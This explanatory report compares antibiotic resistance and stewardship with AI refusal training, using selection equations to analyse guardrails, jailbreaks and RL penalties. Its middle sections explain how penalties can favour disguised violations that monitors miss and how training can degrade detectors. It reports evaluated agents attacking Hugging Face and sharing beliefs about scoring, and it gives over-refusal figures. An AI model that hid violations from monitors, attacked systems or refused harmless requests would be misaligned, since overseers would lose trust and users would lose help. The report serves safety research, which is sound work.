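# Antimicrobial stewardship as a model for AI safety measures: does repeated refusal training breed resistant failures?

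## Antibiotic resistance, stewardship and refusal training explained

Antimicrobial stewardship is the organised effort to give antibiotics only when patients need them, and to choose the right drug, dose and duration. Hospitals and governments pay for it because antibiotics become less effective with use. Each course kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Refusal training is a safety measure for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model to decline requests they judge harmful, such as requests for help making explosives.

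Some harmful requests still get past refusal training, which raises the question of whether the training itself favours them, as penicillin favours the bacteria it fails to kill. If safeguards become less effective with use, developers should reserve the strongest ones for the cases that need them instead of applying them to every model and every request. Otherwise, holding safeguards back leaves gaps without preserving their effectiveness.

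### How bacteria become resistant

Bacterial resistance is an inherited ability to grow at a drug dose that stops other bacteria. Laboratories measure it by the minimum inhibitory concentration, which the 2026 review *Antimicrobial Resistance in Periodontal Disease* describes as the concentration of a drug that completely halts growth. The higher this concentration, the more resistant the strain.

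One source of resistance is mutation, an error in copying DNA. Occasionally an error alters the part of the cell that a drug attacks, such as the proteins to which penicillin binds, and the drug stops working on that cell and its descendants. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Oral Healthcare*, a 2025 review, notes that these errors occur whether or not anybody has used an antibiotic. *Antimicrobial Resistance and Causal Relationship*, another 2025 review, describes the mutations as random but says that high antibiotic pressure then favours the cells that carry them. This is called selection, which means that some variants increase their share of a population because they survive or multiply more than others under given conditions.

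Bacteria also pass genes to one another. In conjugation, a tube forms between two touching cells and a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) passes through it, sometimes into a different species. According to *Unraveling the role of mobile genetic elements in antibiotic resistance transmission* (2025), resistance that arises by mutation rarely spreads between cells, and the worldwide problem depends on gene transfer. A trait that one species acquired while exposed to a drug in one hospital can therefore appear in another species elsewhere.

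Suppose an infection contains a million bacteria, ten of them resistant, and a course of treatment leaves a hundred alive, including all ten resistant ones. The resistant share has risen from one in 100,000 to one in ten, but there are still only ten resistant cells. This is enrichment, in which resistant cells become a larger share of a shrinking population. If the survivors then grow back to a million in the same proportions, the patient carries 100,000 resistant cells, which is a true increase. The same distinction applies to AI, where any safeguard that stops easy failures better than hard ones will make the hard ones a larger share of the failures that remain, even if it has not produced any new ones.

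Whether prescribing fewer antibiotics can reverse resistance depends largely on fitness cost, which is how much worse resistant bacteria survive and reproduce than susceptible ones when the drug is absent. Susceptible bacteria outcompete resistant ones after prescribing falls if the fitness cost is high, but if it is close to zero, prescribing less slows the rise of resistance and does little to reverse it.

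Unlike misuse of most medicines, misuse of antibiotics can also harm patients who never took the drug, because resistant organisms spread from those who did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) notes this in *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019) and reports more than 2.8 million resistant infections and 35,000 deaths a year in the United States. Worldwide, one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 resisted treatment, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) notice on that year's surveillance report.

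### Fleming's warning and an earlier comparison with AI

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, described this harm to others before most people had taken the drug. At the end of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), he imagined a Mr. X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little of it. The streptococci that survive are resistant, and he infects his wife with them. She develops pneumonia, penicillin doesn't cure it, and she dies.

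In his lecture, Fleming warned against underdosing, though it is easy to misremember this as a plea to use less penicillin. He saw no danger in an overdose, since penicillin is almost harmless to people, and his moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough." For AI, the claim that safeguards wear out with use can describe two problems with different remedies. A weak filter that attackers can probe at leisure resembles an underdose and should be made stronger. If a strong filter blocks harmless questions, the better comparison is penicillin taken for a common cold, and the remedy is to use the filter less.

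In *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, Harlan Stewart (2023) of the research group AI Impacts drew lessons for AI by comparing early action on antibiotic resistance with action on AI risk. He compared their timing, novelty, scientific concern, complexity of prediction and feedback.

The two cases looked similar in timing. Doctors had seen resistant staphylococci in 1942, but Stewart dates real urgency to the late 1960s, when more than 80% of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections resisted penicillin and the discovery of new drugs was slowing. Fleming's warning thus came at least twenty years earlier. Both predictions were also complex, though the AI one was more so. Fleming had to foresee cheap supply, a form patients could swallow (sold from 1951) and careless use, whereas forecasts about AI rest on less established theory and on systems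 that nobody can yet study.

Antibiotic resistance was also a less novel threat than AI misalignment, with firmer scientific backing. The experts whom the British government consulted in 1947 all agreed that unrestricted sale of penicillin was dangerous, while 18% of the machine-learning experts in a 2022 survey thought that the problem of aligning AI was either not real or not important. Feedback was better too, at least in the laboratory, but it was slow in policy. Parliament allowed antibiotics in animal feed in 1953, and an official report first called for a partial ban sixteen years later.

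All of this concerns early warning. The AI side of Stewart's comparison is the danger from advanced AI as a whole, with no counterpart to penicillin. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether safeguards become less effective with use.

### What a stewardship programme does

Stewardship is a set of working procedures, and anyone who proposes a similar approach for AI has to say what would correspond to each procedure. The CDC estimates that about 30% of the antibiotics that US acute care hospitals prescribe are unnecessary or poorly chosen, so a stewardship programme can cut many prescriptions without harming patients.

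The strictest procedure requires doctors to get a specialist's approval before prescribing certain drugs. James Cutrell and James Sanders discuss a typical case in the AMA Journal of Ethics issue *Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2024). A doctor orders meropenem, a drug that acts on a very wide range of bacteria, for a delirious 89-year-old who might have a urinary infection. The pharmacist sees little sign of infection in the tests so far and no reason to suspect a highly resistant organism, and suggests the narrower ceftriaxone. The doctor refuses, arguing that a bad outcome would be the doctor's responsibility. The doctor agrees only after the programme's medical director steps in, and complains about pharmacists who act like "antibiotic police". The pharmacist was weighing this patient's interests against those of future patients, while the doctor was responsible only for this patient.

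Review with feedback happens later, when an expert outside the treating team looks at a prescription already under way and suggests changes. The expert often suggests narrowing the spectrum, which means replacing a drug that kills many kinds of bacteria with one that kills the kind the laboratory has found. The expert may also suggest stopping sooner. CDC cites guidelines under which five days of treatment are enough for most uncomplicated pneumonia in adults who respond in good time, and evidence that each additional day raises the risk of harm. Shorter treatment is consistent with Fleming's concern about the size of the dose, because a patient can take a full dose for fewer days.

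Hospitals supply surveillance data for stewardship by counting days of antibiotic therapy and tracking which bacteria resist which drugs. National bodies report such data to the World Health Organization (WHO), but coverage is patchy. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) reports that in 2023, 48% of countries sent the WHO no resistance data, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to make the data reliable. Evidence that stewardship programmes reduce resistance, and not just needless prescribing, is mixed.

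WHO has also sorted the drugs themselves. Its Model List of Essential Medicines (2025) describes three classes:

- **Access** drugs, such as amoxicillin, treat common infections, have a lower potential for resistance, and should be widely available.
- **Watch** drugs, such as meropenem, carry a higher risk of selecting resistant bacteria, and stewardship programmes should make them a main target.
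- **Reserve** drugs, such as colistin, are a last resort against bacteria that resist several other drugs.

Zanichelli, Bartoszko and colleagues (2025), in *WHO definitions for reserve antibiotics*, count 268 antibiotics in the scheme and note that all UN member states have committed to making Access drugs 70% of human antibiotic use by 2030. They also concede that the Reserve class suits rich countries best. In poorer countries, a Watch drug may be the last resort a hospital has, so a rule that protects a drug for the future can be hardest on patients with few alternatives.

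### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model starts out as a predictor of text, with no particular tendency to decline anything. Developers usually begin by showing it example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard formula for the quantity that this step makes as small as possible. For a single example it comes to:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

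*x* is a prompt, *y* is the example answer, split into *n* pieces, and *p* is the probability that the model, with its current internal settings, gives to each next piece of that answer. Making the sum small on average over all the examples makes the example answers probable. The examples come from a general set, which pairs ordinary prompts with helpful answers, and a safety set, which pairs harmful prompts with refusals. The dose of refusals can be low. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that about 5% refusal pairs is enough to get safe answers to some 95% of harmful prompts.

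Too high a dose of refusal training has a side effect called over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In an experiment in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers trained six models on refusals alone, with about 700 examples for each of five categories of harm. The models then refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones. Researchers test for over-refusal with collections such as XSTest, whose prompts look like harmful requests but are safe in intent, according to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026).

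Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person or another model that applies written rules. There are other variants, and they affect the model differently, so refusal training is more like a class of drugs than a single compound. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models of eight to nine billion parameters and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the model computes a refusal.

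Traditional refusal training taught the model either to help fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this approach as brittle when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's summary gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could be useful for a holiday party or a bomb. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training that judges the safety of the answer rather than the intent behind the question, according to its system card. This looks somewhat like using a narrower-spectrum antibiotic, since the model withholds the dangerous detail and helps with the rest.

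People who want dangerous details write jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Partly for this reason, many developers add a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. A guardrail blocks text without changing the model's internal settings. It can therefore favour attacks that get past it, but it doesn't affect which behaviours the model learns unless the developer also trains the model on the guardrail's decisions.

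### What might be selected

The comparison with antibiotics works only if there is a population whose members vary, multiply, and survive the safeguard at different rates. In AI, three things could be that population, and we can infer little about the others from evidence about one.

| Population | Bacterium | Drug | Prescriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks circulating among users | The wording of a jailbreak | Refusals and guardrails in models on the market | The company that deploys the model |
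| Behaviours inside a model during training | A way of answering that can become more or less probable | Training examples and the grader's scores | The developer's training team |
| Know-how passed between AI agents | A technique or belief held in text, files or code | The refusals, monitoring and containment that agents meet | The laboratory or firm that runs the agents |

Attacks circulating among users most closely resemble an infection. People copy a prompt that works, reword it, and drop it when it fails. The same is true of prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. But people vary their attacks deliberately, whereas mutation is random. Developers can also respond quickly by collecting successful attacks and training the model to withstand them (adversarial training), much like redesigning a drug after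 examining the bacterium. Attacks would carry a fitness cost if an elaborate jailbreak drew worse answers than a plain request draws from a model without safeguards.

Resistant bacteria spread from person to person, but a behaviour learned by a model stays in that model unless a developer trains the next model on its output. Because there is only one network, a behaviour's "share" is the probability that the model shows it. Training literally selects behaviours, because it makes whatever scores well more likely. If the grader misses the harm in an answer, that answer scores as well as a good one and survives training. Such a failure counts as resistant only if it persists or spreads because of the safeguard, whereas a failure that training never reached is a gap in coverage.

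The newest candidate is know-how passed between AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, often alongside other agents. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) likens the text and code that agents leave for one another to plasmids, since a useful trick can reach an agent with no common origin. The evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had set up a message board. About ten hours later a new agent found it, received a file of findings from the agent that had started the board, and adopted that agent's mistaken belief about how the evaluators scored the task. Another agent called the conduct on the board clearly unethical and declined to take part. The agents spread ideas, and Chassang acknowledges that the reports do not suggest they made full copies of themselves.

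Chassang draws Fleming's lesson from the comparison: agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards without being contained can learn to get round them and pass the method on. Chassang also argues for restraint, modelled on WHO's Reserve drugs. If the models kept for monitoring and intervention stay ahead of the agents in wide use, those agents have had no chance to adapt to them. Chassang notes that the comparison is limited because agents, unlike bacteria, can reason ahead. A bacterium survives a drug it has never met only by luck, but an agent may work out what a safeguard is likely to do before meeting it. In that case, holding the safeguard in reserve protects it less than it would protect an antibiotic.

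## Mathematical models of selection by drugs, by training and by human attackers

For antibiotics, a short equation gives the level of use above which resistance spreads and below which it declines. Almost the same equation describes reinforcement learning, where it gives a minimum size for penalties. It fits human attackers poorly because they plan ahead and copy one another, so a separate model is needed for them.

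### How much antibiotic use is too much

Let *p* be the share of bacteria that resist a drug, and *u* the fraction of people taking it on a given day. In treated people, resistant bacteria outgrow susceptible ones by an amount *b* per day. In everybody, treated or not, they pay a fitness cost of *c* per day. Their average advantage is therefore *ub* − *c*. The easiest way to follow its effect is through the log-odds of *p*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria, because a steady advantage changes the log-odds at a steady rate:

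$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = ub - c$$

Resistance spreads only if *u* exceeds *c*/*b*. The resistant share then follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising slowly while resistance is rare, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

If *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.05 per day, the threshold is 10%. If 20% of people take the drug, the log-odds of resistance rise by 0.05 a day, and resistance goes from 0.1% of bacteria to 50% in about 138 days. If everyone then stops taking it, resistance falls back to 0.1% in another 138 days.

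Resistance is much harder to control when its fitness cost is low. With *c* at 0.005, the threshold falls to 1%. At 20% use, resistance reaches half the population in only 73 days, and once prescribing stops it takes almost four years to fall back to 0.1%. A programme that cut use from 20% to 5% would reverse resistance at the earlier, higher value of *c* but only slow its rise at this one. Blanquart notes in *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* (2019) that laboratory experiments often, but not always, find a fitness cost.

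These numbers make the threshold easy to see, but real resistance changes far more slowly. Emons, Blanquart and Lehtinen (2025), in *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in Europe, 1998–2019*, fitted curves to 887 combinations of bacterium, drug and country. Where resistance was rising, the median slope of the log-odds was 0.056 per year. At that rate, resistance would take 165 years to go from 1% to 99%. The log-odds in the example above change about as much in a day as they do in a year for these bacteria.

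The predicted shape is often wrong too. Unless antibiotic use is exactly at the threshold, the equation predicts that resistance will either disappear or reach 100%. But 37% of the European series were flat, and another 21% rose and then levelled off short of 100%. Blanquart reviews possible reasons why resistant and susceptible strains coexist. Treated patients give resistant strains a refuge, but a course of antibiotics lasts only days or weeks, which is too brief to explain much. Coexistence is easier to explain if some groups of people take far more antibiotics than others and the groups seldom mix. Resistance may also be linked to another trait that keeps several strains in circulation. *Host population structure and treatment frequency maintain balancing selection on drug resistance* simulates the pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. At European treatment rates, a difference in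 treatment alone kept both kinds of strain in circulation only if resistance reduced a strain's fitness by 2% or less.

Where resistance has levelled off, prescribing less should lower it to a new plateau, though probably not to zero. Emons and colleagues found higher plateaus in countries that used more of a drug, but the link was modest (an average rank correlation of 0.33).

The simple equation sometimes predicts the outcome correctly. In the United Kingdom, use of cefixime against gonorrhoea peaked in 2008 and then fell because treatment was failing. Resistance among men who have sex with men peaked in 2010 and later declined to zero. Blanquart describes a model that other researchers fitted to this decline, which implied that people recovered from resistant infections twice as fast as from susceptible ones. This is a large fitness cost, because faster recovery gives the microbe less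 time to spread to other people. Smaller fitness costs, of up to 10%, barely changed the speed at which resistance spread in the simulations of *Antibiotic-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae Spread Faster with More Treatment, Not More Sexual Partners*.

The equation also assumes that doctors can set *u* freely, which isn't quite true in an outbreak, because treated patients infect fewer people. *A Theoretical Framework to Quantify the Tradeoff Between Individual and Population Benefits* identifies outbreaks in which treating a larger share of patients leads to fewer doses in total, and so to less selection for resistance than restricting treatment would.

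### When a high dose helps and when it backfires

So far the drug has been either present or absent. Fleming's advice to use enough penicillin concerned the size of the dose, and Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, worked out when it holds. They write the probability that resistance emerges in a patient as 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where the hazard *H* depends on the dose *d*:

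$$H(d) = \int_0^{T} m(s,d)\,q(s,d)\,ds + S(d)$$

Here *T* is the length of treatment, *m* is the rate at which resistant mutants appear at time *s*, and *q* is the chance that such a mutant multiplies instead of dying out. *S* is the hazard from resistant cells present before treatment began.

A higher dose lowers *m*, because fewer susceptible cells are left to mutate, but it also raises *q*. Susceptible bacteria use up resources and provoke an immune response, which together keep the few resistant cells from multiplying. Killing the susceptible bacteria quickly removes that check, an effect biologists call competitive release. Resistant cells present from the start benefit in the same way, so *S* can rise as well.

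With no drug, competition holds new resistant mutants down, and at some extreme dose even resistant cells can't grow. The risk of resistance must therefore peak somewhere in between. Doctors can choose only from the range between the smallest dose that works and the largest that patients tolerate, and the safest dose is at one end of that range, depending on where the peak lies.

A small change in how resistant a strain is can change which dose best prevents resistance. In Day and Read's simulated infections, a drug concentration of 0.3 (in arbitrary units) halved the growth of the susceptible strain. The largest tolerable dose prevented resistance best when a concentration of 0.45 halved the resistant strain's growth, but the smallest effective dose was best when it took 0.6. In the second case, high doses produced few but very large outbreaks of the resistant strain, while low doses produced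 more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter. Ankomah and Levin had earlier favoured high doses, but they counted resistance as soon as a single resistant microbe appeared.

Fleming's rule is therefore good advice as long as a tolerable dose still harms resistant cells. For AI, the equivalent of the highest tolerable dose would be the strictest refusal policy that users will accept. If that policy still stops the hardest attacks, there is little reason to use a more lenient one. Otherwise, it matters whether the easy failures were keeping the hard ones rare, which can happen in reinforcement learning because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

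### Reinforcement learning as selection among answers

Consider a language model that can answer a given prompt in a few different ways. It has an internal score *y* for each kind of answer *a*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Let *r*ₐ be the average reward for answer *a*, and *r̄* the average reward over all answers, weighted by their probabilities *π*ₐ. Ordinary gradient training tries to raise *r̄* by changing each answer's score in proportion to the slope of *r̄* with respect to that score, which is *π*ₐ(*r*ₐ − *r̄*). A rare answer's score therefore rises slowly even if its reward is high.

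A method called the natural policy gradient removes this handicap by measuring the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the change in the scores. Technically, it multiplies the slopes by the inverse of a matrix, the Fisher information. For a softmax, the entries of this matrix are *π*ₐ(1 − *π*ₐ) on the diagonal and −*π*ₐ*π*ₖ elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by the vector of differences *r*ₐ − *r̄* gives back exactly the slopes above, so those differences are the natural gradient. Putting them into the softmax gives:

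$$\frac{dy_a}{dt} = r_a - \bar r \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{d\pi_a}{dt} = \pi_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

The equation on the right is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection: a type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. For any two answers, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_k} = r_a - r_k$$

This is the antibiotic equation again, with a difference in reward in place of *ub* − *c*.

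Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, proved a version of this link and built a learning algorithm on it. Developers often train in other ways, but the result doesn't depend much on the method. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, takes the form of the replicator equation when its steps become very small. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that under the ordinary gradient, every policy (a fixed way of answering) that earns less reward than the best one eventually disappears, as it does under the replicator equation, though it may take longer.

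Now suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an answer that breaks the rules earns 1.2, perhaps because the grader likes how helpful it is. A monitor looks for violations, and each one it catches costs the model a penalty. It catches 90% of open violations but only 10% of disguised ones. The expected rewards are then:

| Penalty | Safe answer | Open violation | Disguised violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
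| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.9 |

At a penalty of 1, open violations have a poor expected reward and disguised violations have the highest. Safe answers have the highest expected reward only if the penalty exceeds 2. Between about 0.22 and 2, training eliminates open violations and settles on disguised ones, so an intermediate penalty somewhat resembles Day and Read's intermediate dose.

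The replicator equation can show how long this takes, starting from 90% safe answers, 9% open violations and 1% disguised ones. One unit of time is the training needed to shift the log-odds between two answers by 1 when their rewards differ by 1.

| Training time | Disguised, no penalty | Disguised, penalty of 1 | All violations, no penalty | All violations, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
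| 10 | 4.5% | 2.9% | 45% | 2.9% |
| 45 | 10% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% |

At first the penalty makes both open and disguised violations rarer than they would have been without it. After about time 22, disguised violations are more common than they would have been without the penalty, because it has removed the open violations that would otherwise have taken most of the probability. This is competitive release, and it meets the strict definition of resistance, a failure that spreads because of the safeguard.

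Restraint is still the wrong remedy here, because a lower penalty would bring the open violations back. The developer instead needs the penalty times the catch rate to exceed the extra 0.2 that a violation earns over a safe answer. The developer can do that by raising the penalty above 2, by raising the catch rate for disguised violations from 10% to more than 20%, or by fixing the grader so that violations no longer earn extra.

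### How well the replicator equation fits real training

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on a small language model with one billion parameters. They taught it to respond half of the time as "Alice" and half of the time as "Bob". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then made the model respond as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

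In a variant of the experiment that resembles repeated patching, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions shifted the model each time to the policy that stopped at that year, while accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The researchers had put these policies into the model themselves, so the experiment shows that training selects among policies, but not how often ordinary training has such policies to select from.

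The equation also makes usable forecasts at a larger scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how much more reward a behaviour earned than its alternatives before reinforcement learning began, and fitted a single learning constant to one run. Its replicator-type equation then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 training runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. It also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A developer could use such a forecast to check before training whether a planned penalty is too small.

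A behaviour can also spread without being rewarded itself. Under the replicator equation, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that trait and the reward. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived this relationship for reinforcement learning and found that it closely tracked how traits changed in the language models they trained. If answers that hide something tend to be well written, a reward for good writing will make hiding more common. Such a failure would spread without any penalty, so it wouldn't count as resistance.

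In the equation, a behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded because they never tried them. This is a reason for some optimism about rare failures, but perhaps not a lasting one. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) points out that mutation is undirected, whereas gradient training pushes behaviour in whatever direction raises the reward. A penalty can therefore produce new disguised violations as well as favour existing ones. Behaviours also share internal settings, so selection on one can change others. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that choosing among strategies from the pretraining data can matter more than improving them, which suggests that selection alone accounts for much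 of the effect of at least some training.

Training against a misalignment detector may also make the detector less reliable. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal simulated a model with only four adjustable numbers, one of which was the detector's bias. Whenever the detector reported a problem, training made the model slightly more aligned and the detector slightly less reliable, since either change improved the score. This is the closest parallel to an antibiotic that loses its power with use. The effect would be weaker if fooling the detector also made the model worse at its other tasks, which would be equivalent to a fitness cost.

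In another of their simulations, 10,000 agents drifted into misalignment at different speeds, and developers removed only those whose misalignment they could detect. Undetectable misalignment built up more and more slowly, because the developers caught and replaced most of the agents that drifted fastest. Clymer and colleagues' general hypothesis is that aligned systems drift into misalignment under repeated modification, but they think this is probably false for current language-model agents.

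At least one developer, OpenAI, already practises this kind of stewardship. *Fixed or just hidden?* reports that when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag a training sample, the company leaves the sample's reward unchanged, because a penalty might teach the model to conceal the behaviour. Keeping the flags out of the reward lets the monitors continue to detect misalignment.

### Why imitating refusals is different

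Much refusal training is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Its loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the example refusal. It doesn't score other answers, so training can't reinforce a disguised violation for getting a higher reward.

In a softmax model, imitating refusals under the natural gradient shrinks the probability of every non-refusal by the same proportion. If open violations outnumber disguised ones nine to one at the start, they still do at the end, though both are rarer. The ordinary gradient lowers the scores of the most common wrong answers fastest, so the remaining failures can become a more even mix. Neither gradient favours an answer for being hard to detect.

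Refusal training by imitation does fail, but its failures must have causes other than selection. For example, a prompt may be unlike any in the safety set, or the model may have learned to recognise the wording of harmful requests and not their meaning. Such gaps in coverage call for more and better examples, and rationing the training would widen them. Selection returns if developers let the model write several answers, keep those that a grader accepts, and train on them, because the model then learns to imitate any violation that the grader missed.

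### Attackers who look ahead

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues, treats spam filtering as a game. The spammer can alter a message, but each alteration reduces the spammer's gain, and the filter's designer works out in advance which alterations would still be worth making. In their experiments, a filter designed this way could do much better than one trained on past spam in the usual way.

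Game theorists call a contest like the one between an AI developer and attackers a leader-follower game. The developer moves first by releasing a safeguard, and attackers respond after seeing how it behaves. The developer should therefore pick the safeguard that does best after attackers have adapted, which may not be the one that scores best against today's attacks.

Attackers can also give up. Somebody who values a successful attack at *v*, has a chance *s* of finding one each day, and loses *k* a day in time and trouble will keep searching only if *sv* is greater than *k*. Chassang contrasts this kind of deterrence with selection in a simulated economy, where AI agents grow crops, trade, and decide how much of the resulting beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. The agents act on inherited principles and can't be deterred by the threat of future punishment, so bad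 principles disappear only if their carriers lose out to others. With people, a sufficiently discouraging safeguard can stop an attack that nobody has tried yet.

A simple model shows what the developer can control. Suppose 500 people are looking for a way past a chatbot's safeguards, and each has a 0.001 chance per day of finding one. Between them they succeed every two days on average. The finder posts the attack and everybody uses it until the developer patches it a day later, when the search begins again. Each cycle thus has two days of searching and one day on which an attack works:

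$$\text{share of time with a live attack} = \frac{\text{patch time}}{\text{search time} + \text{patch time}} = \frac{1}{2+1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If better training makes attacks 40 times harder to find, the search takes 80 days and an attack is live about 1% of the time. In practice the share would be lower, because some of the 500 attackers would give up. Faster patching also helps. With the original safeguard, a patch within an hour would reduce the share to about 2%.

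In this model, the chance that an attack succeeds on any given day does not depend on what happened before. A safeguard that the developer withheld for a year would therefore last no longer after its release than one released immediately. Withholding a safeguard protects it only if attackers learn from their failures, so that each attempt makes the next more likely to succeed. Experiments that run attackers against defences over many rounds could test whether attackers learn in this way.

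Fitness cost also works differently for human attackers. A resistant bacterium bears it in every untreated patient, whereas a person who knows a jailbreak can save it in a file and use it only when a plain request fails. Even if the jailbreak draws worse answers, the attacker gets them only on those occasions. Relaxing a safeguard for a while therefore doesn't make people forget how to beat it, and the threshold *c*/*b* has no counterpart here.

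Overuse can still do harm by increasing the number of people searching for attacks. Suppose needless refusals annoy another 500 users with harmless questions enough that they start looking for ways round the filter. The search time halves to one day, and an attack is live half of the time instead of a third, so more people with bad intentions would find one that works. This is the attacker model's best argument for restraint, and it applies to refusing harmless requests, not to refusing harmful ones more reliably.

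### Telling enrichment from a true increase

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, 90 times openly and 10 times subtly. After another round of safety training, it fails openly 9 times and subtly 9 times on the same prompts. Training reduced both kinds of failure, but subtle failures rose from 10% to 50% of the total because open failures fell faster. This is enrichment. If the model had instead failed openly 9 times and subtly 15 times, the number of subtle failures would have increased, not just their share.

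To attribute even a true increase to the safeguard, researchers need to compare it with what would have happened without the safeguard. In the reinforcement-learning example, disguised violations rose from 1% to 2.9% of answers by time 10, but they would have reached 4.5% without the penalty. Disguised violations were more common with the penalty than without it only at later times. A before-and-after study that stopped at time 10 would wrongly suggest that the penalty had increased them.

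Choosing the wrong group to compare can mislead in the same way. Blanquart describes a model of a hospital that introduces a new antibiotic to which no strain is yet resistant. The drug clears strains whether or not they resist the older drugs, so resistance to the older drugs becomes rarer across the hospital. But patients who received the new drug are more likely than others to carry a strain resistant to the older ones, because the drug clears their existing bacteria and the hospital's resident strain then colonises them. A study of individual patients could conclude that the new drug favours resistance, even though it has reduced resistance in the hospital. Comparing users blocked by a new filter with users who never encountered it could lead to a similar mistake, since the blocked users may be the people most inclined to try harder attacks.

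Using a safeguard less can increase one resistant type's share of all resistant cases. *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Macrolide-Resistant Streptococcus pyogenes, Belgium* estimates that when use of macrolides, related drugs and tetracycline falls below 0.62 packages per 1,000 inhabitants per day, one resistant type makes up a growing proportion of resistant strains. This threshold describes competition among resistant strains, so total resistance could be falling at the same time.

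### What each model predicts

The table sets bacteria beside adversarial users, with reinforcement learning in between. The last two rows give the predictions that evidence can check.

| | Bacteria and drugs | Behaviours in reinforcement learning | Adversarial users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | None; mutation is blind | None in the equation, though gradients steer towards reward | People study a safeguard and plan around it |
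| Copying | Cell division, and genes passed between cells | None between models, unless a developer trains one on another's output | Anyone can post an attack for everyone else |
| Cost of switching | Resistant cells pay *c* even when the drug is absent | Any reward that the new behaviour gives up | Close to none; people keep old attacks for when they need them |
| Speed | Usually years or decades | A single training run | Days in the example |
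| Can the defender update every copy at once? | No; a new drug takes years to develop | Yes, before release | Yes for a model on the developer's servers, no for one that people have downloaded |
| If the defender uses the safeguard less | Resistance retreats if *u* falls below *c*/*b*, or settles at a lower plateau | Small penalties let open violations win as well | Known attacks stay available; fewer people search if harmless requests go through |
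| If the defender makes the safeguard stronger | Resistance may become more or less likely, depending on the dose | Violations die out once the penalty times the catch rate exceeds their extra reward | Attacks take longer to find and are live less of the time |

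## Laboratory and clinical experiments on how antibiotic use breeds resistance

European countries that use more of an antibiotic tend to have somewhat more resistance to it, but a correlation between countries can have many causes. Experiments give firmer evidence because researchers decide which bacteria, people or villages get the drug. Antibiotics have raised resistance in experiments on all three, sometimes at doses far too low to cure an infection.

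### Doses too low to stop growth

In *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011) tested whether a drug can select for resistance at concentrations too low to stop susceptible bacteria from growing. Pharmacologists generally assumed it could not, because both susceptible and resistant cells grow at those concentrations and resistance should therefore give no advantage. The researchers used pairs of *Salmonella* or *E. coli* strains that differed only in a resistance gene and a fluorescent colour. They mixed each pair, grew it for up to 80 generations at various doses, and counted the cells of each colour. The method could detect differences in growth rate as small as 0.3%.

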